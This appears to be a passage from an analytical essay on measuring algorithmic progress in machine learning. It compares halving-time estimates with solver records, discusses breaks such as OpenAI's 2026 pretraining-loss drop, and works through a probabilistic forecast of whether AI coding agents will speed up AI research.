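Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in machine learning by compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, because the field has no old solver to rerun on a fixed problem file. An algorithm counts as twice as good if it reaches the same performance with half the operations.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) describes the first well-known estimate of algorithmic progress, made by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown in 2020. Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 open-source image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

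That figure depends on the target. Early models can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, so better algorithms save little. But early models may need enormous amounts of compute to reach a hard target. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold with the choice of target. The choice of time limit causes the same problem in the solver tests.

Their own method avoids a single threshold. They started from a dataset of 124 published image classifiers and fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its compute, the number of training images and its year. In this formula, one year of progress adds 0.159 to a model's "effective compute", and multiplying its actual compute by e, about 2.7, adds 0.154. A year of better algorithms has about the same effect as using e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8, times as much compute. Their full estimate is slightly lower,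 with compute needs halving every nine months, but the 95% interval is 4 to 25 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu left out later re-implementations of old models because these might benefit from newer compilers and libraries. Counting operations instead of seconds also removes most of these tools' direct effect. Solver timings include that effect, so a new compiler would change them more than it would change operation counts.

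For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved every eight months since 2012, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the gains from better data and better training recipes. They trained small models with every combination of the public recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as 12 times more compute would have, and better recipes as much as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they equal about 44 times more compute over six years.

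One series, the nanoGPT speedrun, does use fixed hardware. Entrants in this public contest try to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. According to METR, the time has fallen about 700-fold since GPT-2 in 2019.

| Series | Period | Task | Compute or time halves every | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | matching AlexNet | 16 months | 1.7 |
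| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012–2022 | classifying images | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | predicting text | 8 months | 2.8 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | ten easy benchmarks | 13 months | 1.9 |
| nanoGPT speedrun | 2019–2026 | predicting text, fixed hardware | 9 months | 2.5 |

These rates are far above the 12% a year for LP solvers and 22% for MIP solvers, and they are closer to each other than one would expect from such different methods. But each is an average over many years, so none can show a break.

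### Breaks since 2024

Better-dated evidence comes from scores on tests of ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a stricter check than looking for a bend, because a curve that only follows noise predicts badly.

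On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for ordinary models and one for the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024. The reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI found no speedup on the fourth measure, but it had about a year of earlier data and could easily have missed one. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on the results.

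The main cause here was a new training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The clearest jumps in the solver records also came mostly from methods, such as the dual simplex method and the neural network in Stockfish.

Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 is harder to classify. nostalgebraist suspects it came from a training method that OpenAI had adopted earlier, and points out that the trend in the industry's best score has not sped up twice. Each of the two labs had one twofold speedup, at different times. Another pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data with a step at the arrival of Anthropic's larger Mythos models. The trend after the step is 1.63 times as steep as before, compared with METR's figure of 1.9 for the whole period. dprkay attributes the step to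 the larger models and suspects that the trend is steeper because Anthropic uses them internally.

### The drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest reported bend is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

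That is close to the six years that CPLEX 6.5 gained in one release, and the proposed explanation is similar. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and fixed the problem around March 2026. Two years of ordinary research and a large increase in compute would then have taken effect almost at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described the first model of that period as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the bend is a one-time gain spread over several models, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up. If AI systems now speed up the research itself, the fast rate should continue. With less than a year of data, we can't tell which explanation is right.

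The figure of seven also depends heavily on how slow the old rate was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a rate of 0.156 a year looks very large by comparison. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend. It adds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had never stopped falling.

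Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per unit, so an uncorrected change to longer units would make progress look slower than it was. That could inflate the ratio by flattening the old trend, but the tokenizer changed in 2024 and could not have caused the drop in 2026.

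A fall in loss includes the effect of more compute, so it does not measure algorithmic progress in the sense used for solvers. Loss also leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and Techkoll reports his finding that reinforcement learning greatly raised Anthropic's test scores while barely changing the loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that test scores among those with equal loss still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with an interval of 35% to 75%. The loss would then miss about half of the recent progress.

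The trend in broad test scores did not change in early 2026, according to Techkoll. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long written-out reasoning, which can raise scores without lowering the loss. Progress in one part of the work can then speed up while progress in another slows down, so the total hardly changes.

### What carries over from solvers

The lessons from the solver records that apply to machine learning are mostly about measurement. In both fields, a target that is too easy or too hard changes the measured pace, and developers tune to public tests. A backlog of unused ideas can also produce a jump that looks like a new trend.

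The biggest difference between solver development and AI is the growth of compute. A solver developer tests on roughly the same kind of computer each year, whereas AI companies keep increasing the compute they spend on a training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Old ideas of this kind look better as compute grows, so part of the measured gain comes from the added compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, over which compute changes little, so the distortion in their own figures should be small. It is probably larger in a record that compares models six years apart. Patel and Han make a related point about their own experiment. Much research on model design goes into keeping very large training runs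 from failing, and tests on small models can't measure the value of that work.

Experiments can also take much longer in machine learning. Gurobi's developers can try an idea overnight on thousands of optimization models, while outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, according to gw. A tool that writes code faster helps less when the researcher has to wait for the result. But much research uses small runs, and Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are things automated researchers could simply test. So the share of the work that a tool can speed up may vary a lot within machine learning.

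Goals and spending also change in machine learning. Solvers from 1991 and 2026 can be run on the same MIP instance, whereas AI companies move on to new abilities and models approach the maximum score on old tests. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run, so scores alone may distort progress per dollar. Pretraining loss on a fixed sample comes closest to a permanent measure, but it misses about half of what matters.

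Finally, the new AI tools write code. Of the sixteen earlier tools, only the automatic tuners chose changes on their own, and they could pick only from settings that someone else had built. The strict rate of 11% comes almost entirely from tools that helped people test, share or run their own ideas. That rate is arguably too low for a system that also has the ideas, since such a system adds labour to the field. The early evidence for a higher rate is modest. Coding agents moved SAT solvers ahead by one to three years. In the nanoGPT contest, METR counts five contributions by AI systems, which account for a small share of the progress. An AI system also cut the record time for training an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset by about 23%, which is not unusual for that contest.

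### A worked forecast

Suppose an AI company gives its researchers a much better coding agent. A forecaster wants the probability that algorithmic progress will at least double in speed within three years, mainly because of the agent. Doubling is a reasonable threshold because the speedup from Fishtest, the one strict case, was about that large.

The strict rate of 2/18 is the starting point, and it corresponds to odds of 1 to 8. Now suppose that a year later the company's measurements bend upwards. Such a bend could easily have another cause. Of the fifteen tools that did not cause a break themselves, five were followed by one anyway, which gives (5 + 1) / (15 + 2), or 35%. If the agent really had doubled the pace, a bend would be likely but not certain, say 80%. The odds become

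(1/8) × (0.80 / 0.35) = 0.28

This is a probability of about 22%. A direct count gives nearly the same answer. One of the six breaks that followed a tool was mainly due to the tool, which gives (1 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 25%.

The forecaster may also think that an agent that writes code has better chances than a benchmark or a library. If that triples the odds, the probability rises from 22% to 46%. The solver records give no basis for choosing three, and the tripling changes the forecast as much as the bend did. Carrying the 2% and 25% ends of the strict range through the same steps gives 4% to 43% without the tripling and 12% to 69% with it.

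Turning these probabilities into a forecast requires a rate of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses effective compute, meaning how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. If compute needs halve every eight months, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 8 in two years, or by 64 at twice the pace. The 22% estimate then gives a 78% chance of a factor of roughly 8 and a 22% chance of roughly 64, ignoring outcomes in between.

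The cases in between are probably common. METR's *Notes* summarise an argument by Thomas Kwa that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive with coding agents, because they merge eight times as much code as before. By Cotra's arithmetic, which gives labour and compute equal weight, doubling labour alone makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). Compute needs would then halve every 5.7 months instead of every eight, and algorithms would reduce them about 19-fold in two years instead of 8-fold. Ho and colleagues' interval for the historical pace runs from 5 to 14 months, so a single estimate as uncertain as theirs would not be enough to detect this speedup.
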